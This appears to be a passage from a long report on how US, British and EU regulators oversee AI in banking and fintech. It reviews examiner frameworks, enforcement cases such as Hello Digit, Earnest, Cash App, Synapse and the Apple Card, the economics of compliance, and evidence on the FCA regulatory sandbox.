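Federal examiners kept asking about AI, and by June they were raising it in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters story summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). But regulators have not all taken the same approach. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called for a lighter approach to low-risk uses, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

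On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for the systems that SR 26-2 had left out. The framework follows a recent executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", but it applies to ordinary uses such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. The OCC suggests that controls should depend on how much harm a system could do and how freely it can act, rather than on how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

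The framework also addresses some of the chatbot problems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may adjust the scope and frequency of its checks when a system's answers vary or a vendor keeps updating it. Plans for handling failures may cover outside agents that reach the bank through its normal channels. Examiners could therefore ask a bank how it would contain an assistant like Meta's Muse, even if the bank never approved it.

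The OCC says that none of this sets requirements for banks and that it does not expect them to assess themselves against the document. Banks will surely read it anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask. Morrison Foerster sent its clients a summary nine days after the OCC published the document.

State regulators reach further. On September 16, their association, CSBS, published a guide for AI examinations with suggested questions, documents to request and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). That is a share of banks, not of customers, and the very largest banks are mostly national banks supervised by the OCC.

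The guide also covers state-licensed non-bank financial firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service, and this matters more for newcomers. States are the main regulators of mortgage lenders, money transmitters and similar consumer businesses. A fintech that federal bank examiners never visit may now have to explain its AI to a state examiner.

PYMNTS reports that examiners could still ask a firm that says it doesn't use AI for its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent changes. A startup with 20 employees could probably put together an honest list in an afternoon. A bank with thousands of systems might need months, although it is more likely to have started already.

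The financial industry has its own AI risk management framework, which the Treasury Department announced on February 18, 2026. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, and its 230 control objectives cover areas such as data, validation, vendors and consumer protection, according to Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Many of the objectives specify the evidence a firm should be able to show an auditor. A firm starts with a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, so a firm new to AI does not have to meet every objective at once.

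The framework is voluntary, but Lowenstein, a law firm, says state regulators look to such guidance to learn what good practice is. A fintech could therefore face questions based on standards that banks helped write. FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* calls the framework "a heavy lift", though FTI sells help with such work. If each of the 230 objectives took two working days a year, the total would be 460 days, or about two full-time employees. That would be a tenth of the staff at a 20-person startup but a negligible share at a large bank.

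Several documents now overlap, and which of them a firm has to deal with depends mainly on its licence:

| Firm | SR 26-2 | OCC examiner framework | State examination guide | Industry framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National bank with over $30 billion in assets | Yes, but not for chatbots or agents | Yes | No | Voluntary |
| Small state-chartered bank | Generally not | No | Yes | Voluntary |
| State-licensed fintech lender or money transmitter | No | No | Yes | Voluntary |
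| AI company that only gives advice and needs no licence | No | No | No | Voluntary |

The last row shows the largest gap. An AI company with a read-only debt assistant may talk to far more people about their money than any state-licensed lender, yet no financial examiner has a routine reason to ask how it tested the service. The FTC can act against deceptive answers, but usually only after customers have received them.

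State attorneys general want Congress to act on AI. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their position with that of federal agencies, which kept AI agents outside their guidance throughout the year.

### Head start or delay

The best way to settle the argument would be to compare how long banks and newcomers take to approve the same kind of model. Large banks presumably have much of this information, since an inventory can record when each model enters and leaves validation. But no public figures seem to exist, so claims that validators are slow rest mostly on anecdotes.

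The break-even model gives some idea of how slow they would have to be to matter. In that model, the bank lost $1.5 million in profit by launching a year late, or $125,000 a month. A three-month validation would therefore cost it $375,000. Suppose a botched launch would cost $5 million in refunds and legal fees. Validation would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a launch by 7.5 percentage points:

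$375,000 ÷ $5 million = 7.5%

That seems achievable for a credit model, because validators have decades of practice and can test the model on loans whose outcomes they know. It is much less certain for a chatbot. A three-month review that tests for the wrong things costs just as much and may catch very little. The calculation also leaves out any customers who sign up with a competitor in the meantime and never come back.

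Surveys of what holds firms back don't single out validation. In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of British financial firms, three-quarters of respondents already used AI. They ranked data protection as the greatest regulatory constraint. Among other constraints, they ranked the safety, security and robustness of models first, followed by a shortage of skilled people. A validator would raise the same concerns about robustness, but firms might have them even without model rules.

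The evidence on bank size is also thin. In December 2025, the OCC found that banks of all sizes were exploring AI and that some were using sophisticated models in credit underwriting, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). Neither this finding nor the CSBS survey of community banks shows whether banks with large validation teams made more progress in deploying the same product, or deployed it sooner.

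Not all newcomers escape validation. A fintech that lends through a partner bank supplies the bank with a model, which the bank is supposed to check. Upstart has many partner banks and has presumably answered many questions about how its model works. Newcomers can avoid validation mainly by sticking to advice, where banks' validators are least sure what to do.

Better evidence may come from the 2026 changes. If the old guidance slowed banks down, those with less than $30 billion in assets should now speed up their launches of AI credit models more than banks just above that size. The comparison would work less well for chatbots, which the new guidance leaves out for banks of every size.

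Upstart offers another test because its supervision will become far stricter when its own bank opens, while its model and borrowers should stay much the same. If it then updates its credit model less often, bank supervision probably does slow AI deployment. If it keeps updating at the same pace, something else is probably slowing the banks.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain kept a broader definition of a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its model risk principles, known as SS1/23, since May 17, 2024. Under SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative as well as quantitative, so the rules can cover a chatbot. A senior manager must take personal responsibility for managing the bank's model risk.

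But SS1/23 applies only to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Those are mostly large, established banks, and many newer British banks fall outside it. Comparing large British and American banks can help show whether validation delays deployment. A large British bank that launches a chatbot has to fit it into its model risk process, while a large American bank has no federal model guidance for it. If the British banks launch similar chatbots just as quickly, excluding chatbots from the American guidance probably made little difference.

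The EU's AI Act regulates the use of AI rather than the type of firm. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except where the purpose is to detect financial fraud. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender that uses the system must monitor it and assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. These duties apply to fintechs and AI companies just as they do to banks. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments, delays them until December 2, 2027.

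The Act makes one concession to incumbents by letting financial institutions that already follow EU rules on internal governance count that work toward several of its requirements, including most of the duty to run a quality management system. An AI company that developed an identical credit model would have to build that system from scratch. The bank must still meet the Act's other requirements and produce the documentation for each model. But this is a rare case of a law explicitly letting a bank reuse its existing compliance work for AI, and the bank's tenfold advantage in the break-even model came from assuming such reuse.

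## What enforcement cases show about thin compliance

Validators at a bank try to find a model's faults before customers do. When they miss one, or when a firm has no validators, a regulator may investigate years later and publish an order describing what went wrong. Many of the failures in these orders come from both large banks and startups neglecting ordinary work, such as reading complaints and checking that advertisements are true.

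### A savings app that overdrew its customers

Hello Digit's savings app was a forerunner of the AI agents that banks now block. For $5 a month, it analyzed a customer's checking account, calculated how much the customer could spare, and automatically moved that sum into savings. Digit advertised that it never transferred more than a customer could afford, and it promised to pay the fee for any overdraft it caused.

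Digit's algorithm routinely took too much money from customers' accounts. In an August 2022 order, the CFPB found that the company received complaints about overdrafts every day and had received nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement since 2017. *Algorithmic Action* (2022), from the credit union trade group NAFCU, reports that Digit reimbursed each customer for at most two overdrafts and turned down people who had cancelled the service because of one. Digit also kept much of the interest on customers' savings after telling them it wouldn't.

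Digit paid a $2.7 million penalty and had to give customers at least $68,145, according to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*. If an overdraft fee was about $34, $68,145 would cover only about 2,000 fees, so Digit had probably already paid many of the valid claims. The penalty equaled a year's subscriptions from 45,000 customers.

Any algorithm that estimates how much money people can spare will sometimes be wrong. Digit mainly lacked someone who compared the advertisements with the complaints and had the authority to change the promise or the algorithm. One such person costs far less than a model validation team. The order did not close the service, and Oportun, a lender, had bought Digit eight months earlier.

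### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC (2024) settled with two investment advisers over false claims about AI. From 2019 to 2023, Delphia said it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it had no such capability. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC censured both firms and ordered them to stop, but did not bar them from the business.

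Both firms lacked a check on their marketing. A compliance officer who asked Delphia's engineers to demonstrate the system would have found the problem in an afternoon.

Two cases reported in 2026 also concern what firms told people. *Cleo AI paid $17M to settle allegations it deceived customers* (Appel, 2026) reports that the cash advance app also accepted ten years of compliance obligations. The allegations involved millions of customers, so the payment comes to at most $8.50 per customer. In June, a federal court in Colorado entered a default judgment against a purported investment adviser over misrepresentations in its registration form, according to the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026). Courts enter such judgments when a defendant doesn't contest the case, so this one is weak evidence of how a working firm manages AI.

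### Earnest and disparate impact

Earnest, an online student lender, had used algorithms to decide on loans since 2014. Its three-stage process used "knockout rules" to reject some applicants early, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). One rule rejected people because of their immigration status. One of Earnest's models also used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's school, so a careful borrower could pay more because others from that school had defaulted.

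In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that the school variable in Earnest's models penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for such effects, trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and gave rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for their denials.

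The allegation about the school variable is a disparate impact claim, which concerns unequal outcomes rather than intent. Suppose a lender approves 70 of every 100 white applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants, mostly because of the school variable. It then tests a model without that variable, which predicts defaults almost as well and approves 69 white and 61 Black applicants. Under disparate impact, the lender would struggle to defend the first model because a fairer one works nearly as well. If the law covers only intentional discrimination, applicants have to show that the lender meant to treat them differently, which is hard when the model doesn't use race as an input.

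Newcomers can find this problem with a statistician, data on applicants and a few weeks. Upstart reported similar tests to the CFPB under a no-action letter, a regulator's promise not to pursue a particular product. Earnest paid $2.5 million, dropped the school variable and the immigration rule, and agreed to report regularly to the attorney general. The settlement did not stop it from lending or using AI. According to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), Earnest also had to set up and maintain a detailed governance structure, so the state was in effect making it build the compliance capacity it should already have had.

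### Cash App's missing telephone line

Cash App had more than 56 million accounts when the CFPB issued its order against Block, the app's owner, in January 2025. For years, the phone number on the back of the Cash App card led to a recording that told customers to use the app. Criminals set up fake support lines, and customers who searched the web for help gave the criminals their passwords.

Cash App also mishandled fraud reports. Regulation E required Block to investigate unauthorised transfers, but Block told customers to ask their own banks to reverse the payments, and then contested the banks' requests. This gives some support to banks' fear that they will have to deal with mistakes made by other companies' AI agents.

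Block kept operating Cash App, but it had to pay a $55 million penalty and between $75 million and $120 million to customers, and to provide live support around the clock. Sikder (2025) reports in *CFPB Orders Block to Pay $255 Million for “Compliance and Fraud Failures”* that Block also agreed to pay $80 million to 48 state regulators over its money-laundering controls. Block therefore owed at most $255 million, or about $4.55 per account. If it had saved a dollar per account each year by providing poor support, the savings would have exceeded that amount after five years.

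### Synapse and the sponsor banks

Synapse was a middleman between fintech apps and sponsor banks. The banks usually held customers' money in large pooled accounts instead of separate ones, and a ledger recorded how much belonged to each person. If the ledger was wrong, a bank could know how much money it held but not whose it was.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024 and shut off its services about a month later, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Readies Lawsuit Over Synapse Customer Fund Record-Keeping* (2025). Customers of apps such as Yotta then lost access to their money for weeks or months. One customer, David Schulzinger, had deposited around $53,000. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund* (2025) reports that Synapse, the apps and partner banks such as Evolve Bank & Trust had all failed to keep track of the balances. When the banks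 compared their records with Synapse's, they found that they held $60 million to $90 million less than customers were owed, according to the CFPB.

According to the CFPB's complaint, quoted by Mondaq, some customers said they had lost most of their life savings, and others could not pay for food or rent. Federal deposit insurance did not help, because it pays out when a bank fails, and these banks had not. Crowdfund Insider's *CFPB Allocates $46M to Victims of Synapse Fintech Collapse* reports that Synapse and Evolve blamed each other.

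Synapse had no money left to pay anyone. In August 2025 the CFPB sued it and agreed to a penalty of $1, because the agency can compensate victims from its Civil Penalty Fund only if it has imposed a penalty in their case. About four months later the agency allocated $46,248,291 from the fund to Synapse's customers, according to Fintech Business Weekly, or between 51 and 77 percent of the estimated shortfall. The fund consists of penalties paid by other companies, including $1.7 billion from Wells Fargo in 2022, so an incumbent's penalty may have helped repay a newcomer's customers.

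Comparing the ledger with the banks' balances every day would have exposed the gap while it was small. Synapse needed that control whether or not it used AI, and so will any company whose agent moves money through pooled accounts. Of these cases, the collapse also comes closest to the best test of the compliance argument. Yotta had the same app and customers in the months before and after the shutdown, but it could no longer give people their money without working records and a bank's support.

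Regulators were already restricting some sponsor banks. In 2023 the FDIC issued an order against Cross River Bank over its fair lending controls, which required the bank to get the FDIC's non-objection before taking on new partners or launching new credit products. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve issued an order against Evolve over its anti-money-laundering, risk management and consumer compliance programs, and required approval before the bank added fintech partners. The Fed said its action was independent of Synapse's bankruptcy. Under either order, a fintech with excellent controls could miss out on a partnership because of the bank's earlier failings.

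Lineage Bank, another of Synapse's partners, agreed to a consent order with the FDIC in 2026 (PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026)). By September it had renamed itself Harpeth Bank & Trust and was turning to community banking (PYMNTS's *Ex-Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Rebrands as Harpeth in Community Banking Pivot* (2026)).

It's harder to say how much access newcomers lost overall, because nobody seems to publish a count of fintechs that looked for a sponsor and failed to find one, and new sponsors such as OpenReserve may replace some of those that leave. The change in what a careful sponsor should ask for is clearer. Orrick's *Consumer Finance Regulatory Trends* (2026) advises that the bank set the compliance standards, and that partners plan for a successor bank and for the end of the arrangement. In the break-even model, a newcomer that rents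 a charter needs about 83,000 customers. If daily reconciliation and a backup bank doubled the yearly cost of its link to the sponsor, it would need about 167,000, still far fewer than it would need with its own compliance department.

A recent court ruling gave some help to firms that lend through partner banks. California's financial regulator had sought fines from OppFi, an online lender, arguing that OppFi was the "true lender" of loans made through an out-of-state bank and so could not rely on the bank's right to charge higher interest rates. A state judge rejected the argument, and the regulator is appealing, according to Law360's *Calif. Regulator To Appeal $100M OppFi 'Rent-A-Bank' Loss*.

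### Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo

Goldman Sachs had a large compliance department and a long history with regulators when it launched the Apple Card in 2019. On August 16, its board received a warning that the system for handling disputed charges was "not fully ready". Goldman and Apple launched the card four days later, according to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, a summary of its 2024 order.

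Goldman then missed deadlines for answering disputes, held customers liable for charges before properly investigating them, and sent credit bureaus negative reports about sums still in dispute. It also misled buyers about which Apple purchases would get interest-free instalments. The bank paid a $45 million penalty and had to return $19.8 million to customers. Apple, which had designed the card's interface and advertisements, paid a $25 million penalty.

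Somebody at Goldman found the fault before launch, but nobody was willing to delay the product. Goldman had also never issued a consumer credit card before. Its long experience with traders and corporate clients apparently did not prepare it to handle millions of consumer billing complaints, which is a problem for the argument that incumbents can reuse their compliance capacity for AI products. *US Watchdog Orders Goldman Sachs, Apple to Pay $89 Million* (Gillison, 2024) reports that Goldman was trying to end the partnership by October 2024. *Apple and Goldman Sachs must pay $89 million* (ABC News) reports that the order also barred Goldman from launching another credit card unless it could show that the card would comply with the law.

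Wells Fargo had been lending for well over a century, so inexperience does not explain the violations the CFPB found in 2022. The bank had wrongly repossessed cars, refused thousands of mortgage modifications that borrowers should have received, and charged fees it had no right to charge. These violations affected more than 16 million accounts. An automated fraud filter also froze over a million accounts, leaving customers without access to their money for at least two weeks on average.

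Wells Fargo's filter for suspicious deposits is the closest parallel to a modern AI system. Banks need to stop such deposits, and any filter will flag some innocent customers. But Wells Fargo froze whole accounts when it could have taken milder steps, and it was slow to release them. Good validation would have measured how many innocent customers the filter caught and how soon a person reviewed each case. In the bank's mortgage business, some errors came from faulty software that ran for years, according to the consent order quoted by GlobeSt (2022).

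Wells Fargo paid a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion to customers. It expected an operating loss of about $3.5 billion for the quarter, yet its shares were up 0.7 percent that morning (Fortune, 2022). The Federal Reserve's limit on the bank's growth probably hurt more. Because of earlier risk management failures, the bank could not grow beyond its 2017 size from 2018 until June 2025.

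Both banks survived, but it isn't obvious that compliance capacity was the reason, because they also had enormous amounts of money. Records may have helped in one respect, since Wells Fargo could work out which customers it had harmed and what it owed them. Synapse's customers waited months partly because nobody could work out what they were owed.

### How the penalties compare with revenue

Digit's and Earnest's revenues are not easy to find, but the larger companies publish theirs.

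| Company | Penalties and payments to customers | Yearly figure for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | $3.7 billion | About $74 billion revenue, 2022 | 5% |
| Block | Up to $255 million, including the states' share | $7.5 billion gross profit, 2023 | 3.4% |
| Goldman Sachs | $64.8 million | About $46 billion revenue, 2023 | 0.14% |
| Apple | $25 million | About $391 billion revenue, fiscal 2024 | 0.006% |

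Apple's penalty equals about half an hour of its sales. Block's share is calculated from gross profit, which is smaller than revenue, so it looks larger than it would on the other companies' measure. Payments to customers are also partly refunds of money the firm should never have kept.

No penalty in these cases closed a firm. Synapse, the only one that collapsed, was already bankrupt when the CFPB fined it $1. For a newcomer, losing its bank, its funding or its records seems much more dangerous than a fine.

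### What the public cases leave out

Regulators choose whom to pursue, so a count of these cases can't show that newcomers break the rules more often than banks. Four of the actions, against Digit, Wells Fargo, Block and the Apple Card partners, came from the CFPB under one director, Rohit Chopra, who took a particular interest in technology companies and repeat offenders. Another director might have pursued different firms.

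Banks and fintechs also leave different public records. A bank examiner who finds a fault can send the bank a confidential letter telling it to fix the problem. A regulator that does not examine a fintech often learns of a fault from complaints, and may go straight to a public case. Suppose a group of 100 banks and a group of 100 fintechs have 20 serious faults per group. Examiners find 15 of the banks' faults and settle 12 of them privately, which leaves three public orders. Regulators find only six of the fintechs' faults and publish all six. The fintechs would have twice as many public cases, although both groups had the same number of faults and regulators missed far more of the fintechs' faults.

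Products that never launch don't lead to enforcement orders. If a bank's compliance staff blocked a savings algorithm like Digit's in 2016, they saved customers from overdrafts, but no regulator recorded it, and none would have recorded the blocking of a good algorithm either. Enforcement cases therefore can't measure the benefit of a large compliance department or the loss of good products to its caution.

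Most of the cases also involve older technology, such as savings algorithms, credit models and fraud filters, which fail in ways that regulators already understand. If a chatbot gave thousands of customers slightly different bad advice, the problem would be harder to detect because each customer would see only their own conversation.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The CFPB, which brought most of the large cases above, has since dropped more than half of its enforcement cases. In September 2025 it ended its order against Apple, less than a year after issuing it, and waived any alleged non-compliance (CFPB). But Orrick reported in March 2026 that some investigations had restarted and that virtual examinations might begin in April.

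Bank supervision has narrowed too. *The oversight gap* (Ryan, 2026) describes shrinking staffs at the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC while fintech charters expand. Since November 2, the OCC and the FDIC have used a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice". Such a practice must be likely to cause material harm to the bank's own finances, according to the *September 2026 Regulatory Update* from Ncontracts (2026), which sells compliance software. Examiners can still act formally on violations of banking law. They can raise other concerns informally, but they can't demand a plan or criticise a bank for declining to act.

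For AI, this matters most when customers lose money and the bank doesn't. Suppose a bank's debt assistant gives 100,000 people advice that costs them $200 each, or $20 million in total. Having to repay that would be severe for a small bank but trivial for JPMorgan. Unless the advice broke a law, examiners would find it harder to make the larger bank fix the assistant.

Federal agencies are also abandoning disparate impact. After the CFPB removed it from Regulation B in April, the FTC said on August 7 that it would no longer pursue such claims, according to Ncontracts. The housing department has proposed a similar change to its rule. A lawsuit against the CFPB's change was still active in September, so the federal position could change again.

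Illinois, by contrast, passed a law on July 31 that makes disparate impact a basis for liability in lending from January 2027. It covers credit scoring, automated underwriting, pricing models and fraud tools. Once someone shows a discriminatory effect, the lender must prove that the practice serves a legitimate purpose and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. California, New York and New Jersey also recognise versions of the theory. New Jersey's statute applies to all lenders and to loans for any purpose, according to Cobalt Intelligence's *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting*. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, FBT Gibbons notes.

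A national lender could run one model in Illinois and New Jersey and another elsewhere, but it would then have to test and monitor both. Many lenders will probably find it cheaper to use one model that complies in every state. If they do, Illinois and New Jersey law will also affect loans in states that have no such law.

States are also bringing cases outside fair lending. In March 2026, 13 attorneys general sued a New York lender over what they called hundreds of millions of dollars in hidden fees and interest (Goodwin's *State Attorneys General Sue Lender for Alleged “Bait-and-Switch” Scheme* (2026)). State officials are also using old consumer and licensing laws against AI products sold as substitutes for professionals, including financial advisers, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Colorado has adopted AI rules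 that cover automated decisions in loan servicing and debt collection as well as in new lending, and that specify when a company may refuse a customer's request for human review (PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026)).

Federal orders can also stay in force after policy changes. On July 31, a judge in New Jersey refused to release a bank two years early from a 2022 order over redlining, or avoiding lending in minority neighbourhoods. The Justice Department had supported the bank's request, Ncontracts reports, but about $4.2 million of a $12 million loan subsidy fund had not yet reached borrowers.

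### Whether compliance is worth less when penalties are rare

Suppose the newcomer in the break-even model spends $1 million a year on compliance instead of $5 million. It saves $4 million a year, but if a regulator catches it, it pays $20 million in penalties and refunds. Thin compliance is the cheaper choice if the yearly chance of getting caught is below:

yearly saving ÷ cost of getting caught = $4 million ÷ $20 million = 20%

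If regulators used to catch one in four firms with thin compliance each year and now catch one in ten, thin compliance has become worth the risk. The newcomer also needs fewer customers to break even. With a $1 million compliance department it needs 100,000, while the bank still needs 50,000, so the bank's advantage shrinks from tenfold to twofold. The bank can't cut its costs as easily, because it already spends little extra on the service and supervisors still visit it.

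If the newcomer is caught and loses its sponsor bank as well as paying the fine, it also loses a business worth $50 million, which brings the total loss to $70 million. Thin compliance then saves money only if the yearly chance of getting caught is below 5.7 percent. At one in ten, the newcomer should still spend the $5 million. Sponsor banks, investors and state regulators can therefore keep compliance worthwhile after federal regulators lose interest, provided they check well enough, which Synapse's partners did not.

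Enforcement can come years after the conduct, which weakens the effect of the federal retreat, at least for firms that plan ahead. Delphia's false claims began in 2019 and its penalty came in 2024. The Apple Card case took just as long, and Earnest settled 11 years after it began using its algorithms. A company that launches an AI lender in 2026 could have to answer for it to regulators in 2031, under a different president. A bank has to take that risk seriously because it expects to be in business then, while a startup with 18 months of cash may reasonably worry more about surviving until 2028.

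## Whether regulatory sandboxes close the gap

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests its product on a limited number of real customers under the regulator's supervision, and the regulator may relax some of its rules during the test. A startup with little cash can then learn of the regulator's objections before it launches, rather than from an order years later. Britain's FCA announced the first sandbox in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan's *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022). If sandboxes work, a newcomer can get some of its compliance capacity from the regulator.

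### From application to exit

Advising people on their own debts requires authorisation in Britain, so a startup that wants to test an AI debt assistant there might apply to the FCA's regulatory sandbox. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require the product to fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new, benefit consumers and be ready to test. The firm must also need the sandbox, and one with "significant regulatory compliance resource" or its own FCA supervisor has a weaker case for needing it. Compliance capacity therefore counts against an applicant, which is rare in financial regulation. But the firm still has to show that it can protect its test customers and compensate them if something goes wrong.

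The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* gives the timetable. Staff take two or three weeks to decide whether an application deserves a full assessment, and a panel of senior officials then takes 8 to 12 weeks to accept or reject it. An accepted firm spends about four weeks planning the test with a case officer. If the test involves regulated activities and the firm has no licence, it also applies for restricted authorisation, which covers only the agreed test. Testing normally lasts about six months. The firm then reports its results and, if it wants to carry on, asks the FCA to lift the restrictions. Even without the time needed to get the licence, this adds up to 40 to 45 weeks, or slightly more than half of the startup's 18 months.

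A firm in the sandbox still has to obey the law. The FCA can waive one of its own rules for the test, but not an Act of Parliament. It can explain how a rule applies, or give an informal opinion that the firm follows at its own risk. If guidance and waivers aren't enough, it can write a letter promising not to discipline the firm over the test. The letter expires when the test ends, and customers can still claim compensation. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* warns that this support is no substitute for a compliance consultant, because the firm must work out for itself how to follow the rules.

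### The first year

In the sandbox's first year, 146 firms applied over two rounds and the FCA accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of the 50 had tested or were testing, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). The other nine never tested, in some cases because they couldn't secure the partners they needed. The FCA's *FOI2026/00771* (2026), a freedom of information response, counts 55 acceptances for the same two rounds, so the figures are slightly uncertain.

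Three-quarters of the firms in the first round of the FCA's sandbox completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were moving towards a wider launch. About a third used what they learned to change their business model significantly. These figures are the FCA's assessment of its own programme, and they don't show how many firms went on to launch.

The tests of automated financial advice most resemble the AI debt assistant. In most of them, the FCA had qualified advisers check the software's recommendations. One firm sent customers their report at once but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. These checks protect customers, but the firm has to pay for the advisers the software is supposed to replace. A successful test shows that the software is safe when an adviser checks its recommendations, but the firm still has to find out how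 it performs alone.

Even with the regulator's support, a startup in 2017 could still depend on established firms. Some banks refused to open accounts for sandbox participants, especially those that wanted to handle payments or use distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The FCA complained of apparent blanket refusals, and some firms could not run their tests as planned. Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the requirements for insurers and had to work with an established one. Small firms also had trouble finding customers to test on, and the FCA found that partnerships with large firms helped. In one test, a bank supplied the customers for a small company's savings app.

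The sandbox also reaches few firms, so most that lack compliance capacity will have to get it some other way. The FCA accepted about a third of applicants in the first year and only 14 of 142 in the year to March 2026, though it may not have decided on all of the later applications yet. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* reports that in 2025, 87 percent of applicants to the sandbox or the related advice service were startups with fewer than ten employees.

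### Whether sandbox firms raise more money

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compares firms already in the FCA's sandbox with firms that entered later. The FCA admitted firms in batches, with five cohorts entering between November 2016 and April 2019. Because the FCA eventually accepted both groups, comparing them removes much of the bias that comes from how it selects firms. The study followed 56 firms quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019, excluding those that belonged to large groups such as HSBC and Lloyds.

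Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital over the next two years than firms that had yet to enter, a difference of roughly $700,000. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50 percent over the average of 6.1 percent. The effect on the amount raised peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after around two years. A comparison with 158 similar firms that never entered gave almost the same results.

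The 50 percent figure is easier to interpret than the 15 percent. A firm raised nothing in about 94 of every 100 quarters, so an average percentage change like the 15 percent figure depends partly on how the calculation treats zeros. The economists also tried methods designed for data with many zeros and report effects of similar size.

About 75 percent of sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with about 60 percent of similar firms outside. But this comparison is with outsiders, not with firms waiting to get in, so the difference could simply reflect the FCA's choice of stronger firms. Sandbox firms' chance of receiving a patent in a given quarter also doubled, from 0.8 percent before entry to 1.64 percent after.

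Firms whose chief executive had a law degree or experience of financial law gained about half as much capital from entering the sandbox as other firms did. A case officer's advice presumably helps most when nobody at the firm knows the rules, so the sandbox seems to supply some of the expertise that newcomers lack.

Sandbox entry also seems to reassure investors. After entry, funding from foreign investors rose by 4.3 percent and funding from British investors by 3.2 percent. Funding also rose more from investors new to the firm than from existing ones. Foreign and new investors know least about a startup, so they have the most reason to rely on the FCA's judgement. Young firms gained much more than firms at least four years old, which fits both explanations.

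The sums are small compared with the cost of a full compliance department. In the break-even model, the newcomer spends $5 million a year on its department, so an extra $700,000 would fund it for about seven weeks. The same money would cover a much larger share of compliance costs at a startup that only gives advice, or at one that rents a bank's charter.

### Why a second study found no such gain

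Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts but matched each sandbox firm with a high-growth startup founded in the same year and industry. They compared sandbox firms with their matched startups, and also compared sandbox firms before and after entry.

The sandbox firms had about 22 employees on average, compared with 11 at the firms they were paired with, and raised money in 17.4 percent of quarters, compared with 12.8 percent. But they raised money less often after entering the sandbox (16.2 percent of quarters) than before (19.6 percent), though this difference almost disappears after adjusting for the date, the industry and the firm's age. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mainly identifies good firms and does little to improve them.

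The FCA's selection of firms can make the sandbox look more effective than it is. Suppose the FCA accepts the 30 best of 100 applicants, and those 30 would have raised money twice as often as the other 70 anyway. The accepted firms would then outperform the rejected ones even if the sandbox did nothing for them. Pairing firms by age and industry doesn't fix this, because the FCA also judges firms by their business plans, which the researchers haven't read.

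Comparing a firm with its own past avoids that problem but makes timing matter more. The FCA takes only firms that are ready to test, and those firms are probably also ready to ask investors for money. Their fundraising might have risen that year anyway, which would make the sandbox look more useful than it is. The sandbox can also look less useful than it is if a firm raises money to prepare for it and then needs less afterwards. Cornelli and colleagues found no rise in fundraising before entry, and no link between a firm's age or revenue status and the cohort it joined. These findings make a timing problem less likely but can't rule it out.

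But selection does not explain why the two studies disagree. Hellmann and colleagues repeated their analysis using only sandbox firms, as Cornelli and colleagues had done, and still found no gain. They suggest in a footnote that the difference may come from how each study adjusts for firms' characteristics.

Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entering a sandbox vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. Unless they centred these characteristics on their averages, their headline figure applies to a brand-new firm outside London without a male chief executive. Young firms gained most, so this could raise the figure. But it can't fully explain the figure's size, because the quarter-by-quarter estimates leave out these adjustments and still peak at 13 percent.

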